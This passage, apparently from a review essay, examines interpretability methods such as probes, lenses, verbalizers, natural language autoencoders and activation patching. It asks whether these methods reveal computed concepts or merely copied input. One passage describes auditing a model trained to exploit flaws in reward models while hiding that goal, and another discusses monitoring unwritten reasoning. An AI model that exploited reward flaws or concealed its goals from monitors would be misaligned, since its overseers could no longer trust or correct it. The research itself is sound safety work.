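Shalev Merin therefore extends conditional probing to all the relevant inputs. If an activation only holds copies of two digits, a and b, it has the form f(a) + g(b). A linear probe on such an activation can be no more accurate than a linear probe on a plain list of the two digits. The study calls the second probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. Accuracy above this ceiling shows that the network has combined the digits.

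If a probe can read the sum of two digits from an activation, that doesn't show that the network has added them. At one position in Qwen2.5-7B, probes read four random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, just as they did the sum and the difference. Shalev Merin's next test compares problems that differ only in whether they ask for a + b or a − b, and checks whether the value encoded in the activation changes to match the operation. The first version compared accuracies and failed on a case with a known answer, because everything was already readable. The second version compares how much of the remaining variation each candidate explains, and it passed two new checks. But in small transformers that Shalev Merin trained from scratch, it also gave positive results at positions where the network held the value without using it.

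*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined whether its probes read the correct answer from the model or did the arithmetic themselves. Probes at layer 5 recovered the numbers in the problem almost perfectly, but only probes at deeper layers predicted the correct result with high accuracy. The paper argues that if the probes were doing the arithmetic, they should have succeeded at layer 5. The comparison is sensible because it varies the layer and keeps the type of probe the same. But between those layers the network may simply have mixed the two numbers, which would make many functions of them easier to read, including ones the network never uses.

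### Testing on words the probe has not seen

A researcher can also split the data by word instead of by sentence. If a probe for states trains on Dallas and Oakland and the test contains only other cities, the probe can't succeed by memorising the state for each training city. The embeddings may still place Texan cities close together, because people write about them in similar contexts, so the embedding baseline is still necessary.

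In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) combined two controls for questions about spelling, such as naming the last letter of a word. They tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the words in the training and test data separate, and set a baseline using predictors given only simple properties of the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it.

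The floor mattered most for counting how often a letter occurs. Always giving the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time, and predicting from word length alone was right 43.9% of the time, since a word with three copies of a letter has to be fairly long. Even with lengths balanced, knowing only which letter was being counted gave 46% accuracy, and knowing only the number of repeated letters gave 59%. Only 2 of the 16 models beat the floor on the original task, but 14 did after a redesign removed all three shortcuts.

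To find out whether a model stores spelling with the word or produces it on request, Acharya and colleagues compared the word's own tokens, in a sentence with no question or request, with the end of a prompt requesting the property. Probes read the first, last and most frequent letter from the word's own tokens above the floor in all 16 models. The token embedding, before any layer had run, already contained 73% of this signal for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first letter.

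A second signal appeared at the end of the prompt when the question asked for the property. For the last letter, about 70% of the effect of asking depended on that specific question, and a different question about the word's letters added little. This signal grew with model size, but only in the second half of the network. An early bump also appeared at about 10% of the depth. It was similar in models of every size and may come from attention carrying the spelling to the neighbouring token.

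Word length, by contrast, showed essentially no linear signal above the floor at the word's own tokens. With three worked examples in the prompt, the signal at the final position reached 38 points above the floor. The network therefore seems to compute length when the prompt calls for it.

The study held out words but not tokens, so an unseen test word can end in the same token as a training word. Part of the score for the last letter at layer 0, the embedding layer, may come from recognising that token. Splitting the data by token would settle this. Acharya and colleagues also leave open whether the late signal reflects a computation, information gathered from several of the word's tokens, or a change of format that makes the information easier for a linear probe to read.

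### Predicting the activation from the features

All of these probes go from the activation to the property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, go the other way and predict the activation from a list of features, such as the word and its grammatical role. They fit a linear regression and measure the unexplained variance:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the regression's squared error, and SS_tot is the total squared variation in the activations. They then drop one group of features, fit the regression again and measure how much UV rises. If grammar were only a by-product of word identity, dropping the grammatical features while keeping the words would not raise UV.

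At every layer of BERT, dropping the word features raised the error more than dropping the grammatical features did. But dropping the grammatical features also raised it, so Shen and colleagues reject the idea that word identity fully explains why probes can read syntax. Their choice of features weakens this evidence. The grammatical features include the word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every input, so position may explain some of the increase in error from dropping them. The word features are a separate model's word embeddings, which may not capture everything about a word that BERT's own embeddings do.

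The method is most useful for showing that a probe can read a feature even when that feature explains little of the variation in the activations. Shen and colleagues tuned a speech model to recognise speakers, and an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with some success, although the sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers' activations.

### Concepts in the first layers

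If concepts formed gradually with depth, the first layers should contain few of them. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, looked at 35 models and seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment. For texts with the concept (A) and without it (B), the separation at layer l is

S(l) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √( ½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B) )

where μ is the mean activation of a group and tr Σ its total variance. The curve often had more than one peak, and Henry's method found an average of 2.2 regions of separation for each concept in each model. In dozens of cases, one of these regions was in the first or second layer, mostly for concepts with strong cue words. Credibility often appeared early, though in GPT-2 XL its highest peak was at layer 45 of 48.

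The likely explanation is that words such as "reliable" and "dubious" separate the two groups of texts before the network has done much processing. Henry tested this by comparing the direction that separates the groups with the embeddings of such words. If the early direction comes from these cue words, it should resemble their embeddings more than the late direction does. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 for both directions, and 34 comparisons showed no significant difference (p = 0.82).

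Henry reports that the check does not confirm the explanation, but the check does little to refute it either. The activations came from the last token of each text, so any earlier cue word could affect them only through attention, which transforms the information it moves. A direction can depend entirely on a few words without resembling any of their embeddings. Training a probe on the average of the input embeddings, as *What are They Thinking?* did for ambition, would test the explanation more directly.

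Henry's study also shows how much a concept's measured depth depends on how the peak is chosen. The first version, from May 2026, reported that concepts appear in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. Henry could not reproduce this result in the August version, which gives a correlation of 0.05, indistinguishable from no agreement. That figure uses the region with the highest combined score for height, width and coherence. The same data give 0.43 if the region with the tallest peak is used instead.

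### Features that respond to single words

A concept direction depends on which two groups are compared. Armstrong and colleagues first took the activation for a question with its correct answer and subtracted the activation for the same question without an answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but using it to pick the right answer in Gemma-2-2B gave an accuracy of only 27.6%, compared with 44.4% for the model's own probabilities, because it had captured the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. When they subtracted the activations for wrong answers instead, accuracy at the same layer rose to 66.5%.

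The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. To find features for reasoning, researchers often compare texts with written-out reasoning to texts without it, and keep the features that differ most. But written-out reasoning also contains a lot of "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the words that accompany it.

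They give a simple mathematical reason to expect the latter. Suppose the activation for a reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue word and g is the rest, which varies from text to text and spreads over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activation. In this model, the penalty shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue is a single large coordinate and survives. The rest consists of many coordinates with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and as k grows, nearly all of them fall below the threshold.

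Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, inserted a few of them into web text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. It rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations for between 45% and 90% of the features. This is a lenient threshold, especially since they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations that they report in detail, between 23% and 66% of the features passed the stricter threshold of 0.8.

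Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated each feature, often with openings like "Let's break down". It also rephrased reasoning texts until the activation nearly vanished. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

A search with up to ten attempts per feature is a demanding test, and features for less disputed concepts might fail it too. The test also doesn't cover reasoning that a model spreads over many features. Still, Ma and colleagues chose middle-to-late layers because features in the middle layers depend least on particular tokens. Even there, inserting a few words activated many features that had looked like reasoning.

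### What a peak supports after the controls

Suppose a probe for the state in the Dallas prompt peaks at layer 20 and passes all these controls: it improves on what can be read from the input tokens together, works for cities outside its training data, and holds up under paraphrases and distractors. We could then say that by layer 20 the network has put the state into a form that a simple probe can read and that the words alone did not provide. This is good evidence for the first condition of a computed concept, and the paraphrase results are some evidence for the second.

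Even if the controlled probe curve peaks at layer 20, that layer may not be where the model computes the concept. A concept formed at layer 12 can stay in the residual stream and become easier to read as other information fades. The layers where the curve first rises are better candidates than the peak, but they are not conclusive, because attention may have brought in a state that the network computed at another position.

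The peak also would not show that later layers use the state. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. The model never writes the country's name. From layer 12 on, a probe could read the country at a later token with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing the whole vector at that token did not change the answer.

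## Descriptions of activations in words, and whether they only restate the prompt

A probe won't find Texas in the activations from the Dallas prompt unless a researcher thinks to label the state. Methods that turn activations into words don't require the researcher to guess the concept in advance. But if such a method outputs "Texas", the model may have worked out the state, or the method may have picked up "Dallas" from the activation and inferred Texas itself.

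### From a vector to words

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. It takes the vector at position i after layer j and treats it as if no layers remained:

p_j = softmax(W_U LN(h_i^(j)))

The readout is the set of tokens with the highest probabilities. After the last layer, the readout at the final position is the model's prediction, so the lens can only show the output word there. Before the first layer, the vector is the input embedding, and in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the readout is usually the input token.

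Two later versions translate the vector before reading it. The tuned lens learns a linear map and an offset for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, which pulls its readouts towards the output word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses averaged derivatives of the later layers to map the vector to the last layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a variant that fits a separate map to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters with poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

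Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts an activation vector from one prompt into a second prompt and lets a model continue the text. Suppose the second prompt asks for the capital of the state containing x, and the vector replaces the activation at x. If the vector is the one for "Dallas" from before the first layer, inserting it at that same depth is equivalent to typing "Dallas" into the second prompt. An answer of "Austin" then shows only that the model can answer the second prompt. A late-layer vector from the end of the original prompt may already carry "Austin", in which case the model only has to repeat it.

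A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Patchscopes uses a verbalizer with no training for this task, often a copy of the model under study. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, so that it can answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added classification tasks and a task of predicting the surrounding text, which rewards a verbalizer for recovering input words and anticipating output words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained some verbalizers on a similar task, using two or three million examples of reproducing the preceding text. Even after further training on answering questions, these verbalizers ignored the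 question on one test and tried to reproduce the text.

### A baseline that sees only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether descriptions of activations in words contain anything that prompting could not reveal. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

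Their first test used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. It covers six relations, such as a country and its currency, an athlete and their sport, or a star and its constellation. The target model processes a text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object from the activations. An answer counts as correct if the object appears in the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues used copies of the same model as target and verbalizer, and averaged over activations from layers 1 to 15. For the baseline, they gave the model the original text and the question, without activations.

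With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained verbalizer 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. The trained verbalizer beat the baseline on both athlete relations in Llama, by 0.84 to 0.76 for the sport and 0.66 to 0.59 for the position. The baseline's answers were often wordier, though, so some may have exceeded the 20-token limit.

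These results show that a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence of privileged information, but they don't show where the verbalizer's answers came from. Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with access to privileged knowledge should have done better than the baseline. But the two models were copies of each other and knew the same currencies, so a verbalizer that read "dollar" from the activations could still have tied with the baseline.

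### Rebuilding the prompt from layer 15

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that every layer preserves the prompt in principle, but a verbalizer might be unable to recover it. Li and colleagues therefore trained separate models on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to a language model that had no access to the activations.

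With activations from all positions, an ordinary Llama model answering from the reconstructed text averaged 0.64 across the six relations. The trained verbalizer, given the layer 15 activations directly, averaged 0.61. Layer 15 is about halfway through this model, so a verbalizer can still answer from the prompt when its activations come from the middle of a network.

Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate. With the better of two reconstruction models, answers based on the reconstructed text were still right 21% to 49% of the time on five of the relations. Patchscopes was right 7% to 16% of the time on these relations when it inserted the layer-15 vector at a single layer. It normally inserts the vector at every layer in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. Under that more generous rule, it reached 73% for an athlete's sport, compared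 with 49% from reconstructed text.

Li and colleagues' tables for the layer-15 comparison show that the trained verbalizer still did better than reconstruction on the athlete relations, and Patchscopes did marginally better on constellations, although they write that reconstruction always came out ahead. The test rules out the objection that layer 15 holds too little information about the prompt to answer the questions. It doesn't show that verbalizers reconstruct the prompt, and the athlete results leave open the possibility that the trained verbalizer does more than that.

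### When the two models know different things

The third test separates the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer was never given this material, so it could get the attributes only from the activations or by guessing.

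In the first version, the attributes matched what someone might guess from the names. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but this is not clear evidence that it read the country from the activations, because a model that was given only the text and had not learned about these people scored 36%. Shuffling the attributes among the people lowered the verbalizer's accuracy to 3%. Given activations from a target trained on the shuffled attributes, the verbalizer named the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. When the names and attributes were also fictional, both verbalization methods scored zero on all six attributes.

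Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on an extended set of fictional people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The table shows the accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Who knows the fictional facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target (original fictional set) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models (extended set) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer (extended set) | 0.27 | 0.37 |

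The last two rows show that the verbalizers did as well on a target that was never trained on information about these people as on one that was. These scores therefore can't be evidence of what the target had learned. The short list of possible answers also makes lucky guesses common, especially for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts.

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence against verbalizers. On the extended set, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the attributes may have been hard to read with any method. The experiments also used models of about 8 billion parameters and activations from the first half of the network. A larger model or a later layer might give a different result.

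Li and colleagues suggest a better test, using questions that the verbalizer and the target model answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's own knowledge explains the change.

### A concept that nobody names

Another approach is to look for a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) uses two-hop questions, which require an intermediate step, as the Dallas prompt does. One example is "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", where the intermediate concept is "elephant" and the answer is "Africa".

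Their method turns activations into pictures. It works on unified models, which produce both text and images. Braun and colleagues take the vector at a word such as "animal" and insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The same model's image generator then draws the result. Because vectors at different layers differ in their average and spread, they first adjust the vector from layer ℓ to suit the insertion layer R:

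v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖, where x = h − μ_ℓ and D = diag(σ_R / σ_ℓ)

Here μ is a layer's average vector, σ is the spread of each coordinate around it, and s_R is the typical distance of a vector from the average at layer R. These values come from unrelated text, so the method involves no training on pictures.

Braun and colleagues wrote 16 two-hop questions and, for each model, kept the 12 to 15 that it answered correctly without naming the connecting object. They drew each activation three times, and three other models judged what each drawing showed. They counted a reading as successful if at least two judges recognised the object in at least two of the drawings. The method recovered the object for at least two thirds of the questions in all five models tested when the vector was taken at the last word of the description, from the insertion layer.

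That figure is probably too high for such questions in general. On a larger set of new questions in three of the models, the method recovered the object in 10 of 35, 15 of 30 and 8 of 39 cases, a third on average, even though success at any of several layers and either of two positions counted. The context still clearly matters, because the average fell to 3% when Braun and colleagues typed the word itself into the drawing request, without its activation.

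Depth mattered most at the position just before the answer. In Show-o2, a model with 28 layers, the method recovered the object at this position for none of the 15 questions at layers 20 and 22, 11 at layer 24, 3 at layer 26 and none at layer 27. To check whether the method still worked near the output, Braun and colleagues also used it to read the object's name from a plain sentence, "Yesterday I saw an elephant on my way home." This succeeded for all 15 objects at every one of these layers. At the last word of the description, the method still recovered the object for 10 questions at layer 27. The object seems to have faded only at the position where the model was about to write the answer.

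An elephant in the picture can't be a direct copy of an input or output word. But the generator might have received "biggest land animal" and derived the elephant from that. In BAGEL, the insertion layer is layer 8 of 28, which leaves many layers where this could happen. In Show-o2 it is layer 27, the last when counting from zero, so the late appearance and disappearance of the object in that model are harder to explain this way.

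Braun and colleagues got weaker results from a stricter test, which paired descriptions that end in the same word. In one pair, both descriptions end in "trunk", but one describes an elephant and the other a tree, without naming either. Both pictures had to show the right object. Show-o2 succeeded on 8 of 30 pairs, where chance would give about 4, and BAGEL on only 2.

The method also affects whether the concept appears. At the insertion layer, the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens placed the object's name among their ten most likely tokens for at most four questions in any model. At the best later position and layer, the logit lens found the name for 13 of 14 questions in SenseNova-U1 and 8 of 12 in HunyuanImage-3.0, where the pictures showed the object for only 1. The tuned lens found the fewest names in every model, as expected of a method trained to predict the output. Braun and colleagues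 warn that failing to picture a concept doesn't mean the activation lacks it. A successful reading also doesn't show that the model used the concept of an elephant to arrive at Africa.

### Newer verbalizers and the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their activation oracles on information missing from the prompt. They used a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The word is stored in the model's weights, so a verbalizer can't find it by repeating the text, but it might still infer the word from the hints.

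Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, use "text inversion" to mean that a verbalizer can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. They suspect that the LatentQA data encourage this, because the questions are about details of a user's prompt that are often hard to recover from activations in any other way. For their own training data, they had another language model split a piece of the studied model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

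Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all the paper's changes together raised it to 0.435. The design makes it harder to succeed by restating the prompt. It protects less against output copying, because the second part is what the model went on to write, and the activations may already encode some of those words.

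Bauer and colleagues also compared an oracle with a model that had the full text, on the task of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered from the text, so the activations had an advantage over the text on this task, unlike on Li and colleagues' benchmark. In a separate comparison of layers, oracles worked best with activations from 62% of the model's depth, but scored only 0.025 higher on the benchmark than with activations from half depth. As with probes, the layer where an oracle works best need not be where the model computes anything.

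Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, need no questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation h from the description z alone. Training minimises the average squared error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the second model. The descriptions of three Claude models preserved enough to explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

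A description could achieve a low error by quoting the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes do quote sentences from it. They argue that complete copying is impossible, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But a summary would fit, and the first stage of training teaches both models with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text. That stage alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance. They also grant that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations, which they use to compare autoencoders with one another.

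Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model is a better test. In earlier work, researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in the models that score AI answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws while hiding that it did so. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study even when the prompt was as generic as "What is your hidden goal?", so those descriptions weren't just restating the prompt. But the verbalizer could have drawn on what it had already learned about the study, because it started as a copy of the audited model. Li and colleagues' scores were uninformative in this same situation.

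Comparing layers gives some reason to think the activations mattered. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the flawed scoring models. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned specific flaws. Both autoencoders started with the same knowledge, but the researchers trained them separately, so the difference could also come from training.

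Editing a description can test whether its content affects the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name the answer, so output copying doesn't easily explain the result. However, the system prompt did state the reward, so the experiment is evidence that the model used this information, but not that it formed a new concept.

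Descriptions also contain false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method in several ways, including using activations from multiple layers and positions. They also tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint that influenced the model, or something the model silently made up. Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some got worse with further training, so a better reconstruction of the activation does not guarantee a more useful description.

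Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions. In their own case studies, they used the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checked these by other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

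## Patching whole activations layer by layer

A verbalizer can name a concept that the model never uses. Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the concept, but replacing a whole vector also transfers any copied words it carries. Several groups have dealt with this by choosing their two prompts so that a copied answer would be wrong.

### Swapping the end of a translation prompt

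Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a list of five translated words and a sixth word to translate. In their main example, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, so the answer is "libro". The base prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. The prompts differ in both concept and output language, so there are four possible answers, one for each concept in each language. At one layer at a time, they replaced the base prompt's vector at the last position with the source prompt's. They then averaged each answer's probability over 200 pairs of prompts.

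| Layer of the patch | Most likely output | Could a copied word explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, the base answer | Yes, since both prompts end in the same token |
| 12 to 16 | "Limone", lemon in Italian | Only a copy of the language's name |
| 17 to 31 | "Libro", the source answer | Yes, a copy of the output word |

Both prompts end in an opening quotation mark, so the patch should have no effect while the vector holds little more than that token. Dumas and colleagues tested what else it holds by using unusual source prompts. One was a list in the same layout but with random words in random languages, and patching layers 0 to 11 from it did not hurt the translation. The vectors at those layers therefore seem to contain nothing specific to the translation task.

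When the source prompt had "@" in place of the quotation marks, patches in the first few layers made the right answer less likely, but patches in layers 5 to 11 had little effect. In those later layers, the vector seems to mark where the answer goes, whichever symbol is used. This is a modest example of a representation that stays the same when the token changes, and it appears in the first third of the network.

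The late result would be expected if patching copied the output word. Dumas and colleagues also inserted the source vectors into a Patchscopes prompt that only has the model repeat a word, and the model produced the Italian word from layer 16 onwards. This could happen because the vector already carries "libro", or because it carries the concept and the language separately and the remaining layers combine them.

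Only the middle result is hard to explain as copying an answer, because neither prompt would have produced "limone" without the patch. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model first works out the output language and then the concept. But the source prompt has the word "Italiano" just before the last quotation mark, and attention could have copied that word to the final position, so the language information there may be only the language's name. The experiment does show that the language and the concept reach this position at different depths.

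The order may also be specific to this model and task. The "limone" effect was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the two steps overlap more in those models. Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

### Swapping the word to be translated

Patching at the word to be translated transfers the concept only when the patch starts early, anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. The model then answers with the Chinese word for "book". The source prompt called for Italian, so its vector can't simply have carried a finished answer to the output.

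Input copying, however, predicts the whole curve. If the vector holds only the German word "Buch", the patched run resembles a French-to-Chinese list containing a German word, and a capable model could still translate that word. The word can stay in the residual stream until layer 15, and its information has reached the last position by layer 16.

Dumas and colleagues therefore compared two hypotheses. The first is that the model represents a concept independently of language and then expresses it in the required language. The second is that every representation is tied to a word in a particular language, and the model needs a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages.

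To decide between them, they took the same concept from several source prompts in different languages and patched in the average:

h^(α)(base) ← (1/k) Σ_i h^(α)(source i), for every layer α from j to the last

Suppose the first hypothesis is right, and each vector is the sum of a part for the concept, z_C, and a part for the language, z_i. The average is then

z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_i

and the concept survives intact. On the second hypothesis, Dumas and colleagues expected the average to be a mixture of several words that interfere with one another, which should make translation worse.

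The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the base prompt still translated from French to Chinese. The average of the source words' vectors worked better than the vector for the German word alone. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

Averaging often improves a measurement by cancelling noise, so the researchers also averaged over five lists of examples that all translated from German to Italian. This did not help. The improvement must therefore be related to using several languages.

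### What the average can and cannot exclude

The averaged patch worked from any starting layer j between 0 and 15, but each patch also overwrote all later layers at that position, so this result doesn't show that Llama 2 has language-neutral concepts from the first layer. Even when j is 0, the vectors at layers 16 to 20, where the last position seems to pick up the concept, are averages of vectors that the model computed normally from single words. The model never had to compute anything from the average of five embeddings. Testing the early layers would require inserting the average at layer 0 only and letting the rest of the network run on it.

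Another weakness is that Chinese was both one of the five source languages and the language of the required answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. A second experiment avoids this problem by asking for a dictionary definition in English, which a model can't write by copying a single word. Dumas and colleagues put averaged vectors into the prompt, using source words from languages other than English. The resulting definitions were at least as similar to reference definitions as those the model wrote when the prompt contained the English word.

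The prediction of interference is also less certain than it looks. An attention head applies a fixed linear map to each vector it reads. Apart from normalisation and changes in how much attention each position gets, the result for the average of five vectors is the average of the five separate results. If "Buch", "libro" and the others each led to the Chinese word by a separate route, their contributions could add up instead of interfering. Dumas and colleagues compare the improvement to a majority vote, and a vote among words would also produce an improvement.

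The averaging test is therefore good evidence that the model does not depend on one particular input word, as the second condition for a computed concept requires. It is weaker evidence that the five words share a single representation. The concepts were also simple, drawn from a list of 200 easily pictured words, and Dumas and colleagues note that concepts tied to one language might behave differently.

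### One prompt's question and another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a different way of ruling out a copied answer. Their ORION collection has 15 datasets in which every prompt consists of a context and a request, such as a short story and a question about it. Any request in a dataset also makes sense with any other context from that dataset. If R is a request and C a context, R(C) is the right answer, and a patch at the last position has three outcomes of interest:

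- R_base(C_base), the base answer, if the patch changes nothing
- R_source(C_source), the source answer, if the vector already carries it
- R_source(C_base), the answer to the source's question about the base's story, if the vector carries only the question

Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the base prompt asks for the main character's name in a story set in Paris. If the patched model answers "Paris", an answer neither run gives on its own, it has combined the source prompt's question with the base prompt's story.

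In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 left the base answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the source answer. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source's question about the base's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 model-dataset pairs where the model solved the task at least 70% of the time. In 98 of these pairs, this mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the right answer.

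They also used the effect to protect models from distracting text that triggers an unrelated answer. Patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on such inputs from 15.5% to 97.5%, so one vector can specify the question for many different stories.

Output copying can't explain the mixed answers, but input copying might. In one sample prompt, the story mentions "the lively city of Valencia" and the question is "What is the city of the story?" A vector that had copied the word "city" would help later layers find the name by matching that word in the story. Variengien and Winsor ran a version in which one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after. The mixed answers still appeared, and Variengien and Winsor conclude that the vector represents the question's meaning rather than surface features of the text.

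This rules out an explanation based on the prompt's layout, but the word "city" could survive the change of order. It would help to phrase the request in one prompt as "Where does the story take place?" and leave the other prompt unchanged.

Variengien and Winsor think that Pythia-2.8b does much of the work of interpreting the question before layer 15, at the positions of the question's own words, and that the effect appears suddenly at layer 15 because the result reaches the last position there. The effect peaked earlier for tasks that only require continuing a repeated pattern, where the request amounts to copying previous tokens. But in Llama 2 70B it peaked between layers 39 and 43 for all tasks. In large models, the most abstract of the pattern tasks did not show the effect at all.

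The components inside the layers are not divided as cleanly as the layers themselves. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads helped produce the answer only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco.

### The same judgement in different label words

Although a model can carry a question to the last position by copying a word, it can't get a judgement that way if the prompt never states it. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) studied tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. In one task, the model judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. The source prompt labels its examples "true" and "false", while the base prompt uses arbitrary words such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

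Tao and colleagues paired prompts that had different test sentences and different judgements. For example, the model might answer "true" to the source prompt and "dog" to the base prompt. If the vector at the last position carries the judgement but not the word for it, the patched model should answer "cat", the base prompt's word for the source judgement. They left out the last layer because a patch there just replaces the output.

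In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, patches up to layer 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". With patches at layers 18 to 20, the model gave the expected label at least 70% of the time for nearly all the sets of label words tested. From layer 21 on, it gradually shifted to answering with the source's own word, "true". Counting any transfer of the source's judgement as a success would have merged these last two stages, although only the results from layers 18 to 20 rule out a copied output word.

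Similar patterns appeared in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on film reviews as well as pairs of sentences. The results were less tidy for news articles with four topic labels. The source's labels took over sooner, and some patched runs produced words that belonged to neither set of labels, such as "politics" for an article in the category "world". This suggests that the vector contained information about the topic and not just the label, although that information might have come from words in the article.

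Tao and colleagues raise an objection to their main result. The vector might carry the whole test example from the source, and the base model could then classify the sentences itself and label them "cat". That would be input copying on a larger scale. To check, they gave the source prompt a different task on the same kind of sentence pairs, such as detecting a negation. The base prompt kept the original task, and both prompts used "true" and "false". If the base model were classifying the example itself, it would apply the original task's rule, which is the wrong one for the source example.

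In almost all cases, patched outputs matched the source's answer well above chance at layers before those where the source's own label words took over in the first experiment. This is evidence that the vector carries more than the sentences. But the vector could carry just the sentences and the source's rule, with later layers computing the judgement. Tao and colleagues treat this control as weaker than the main experiment, partly because the tasks peaked at different layers. They also don't claim that the models perform logical inference on these tasks, because a simpler cue could produce the same judgement.

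### What the onset of an effect marks

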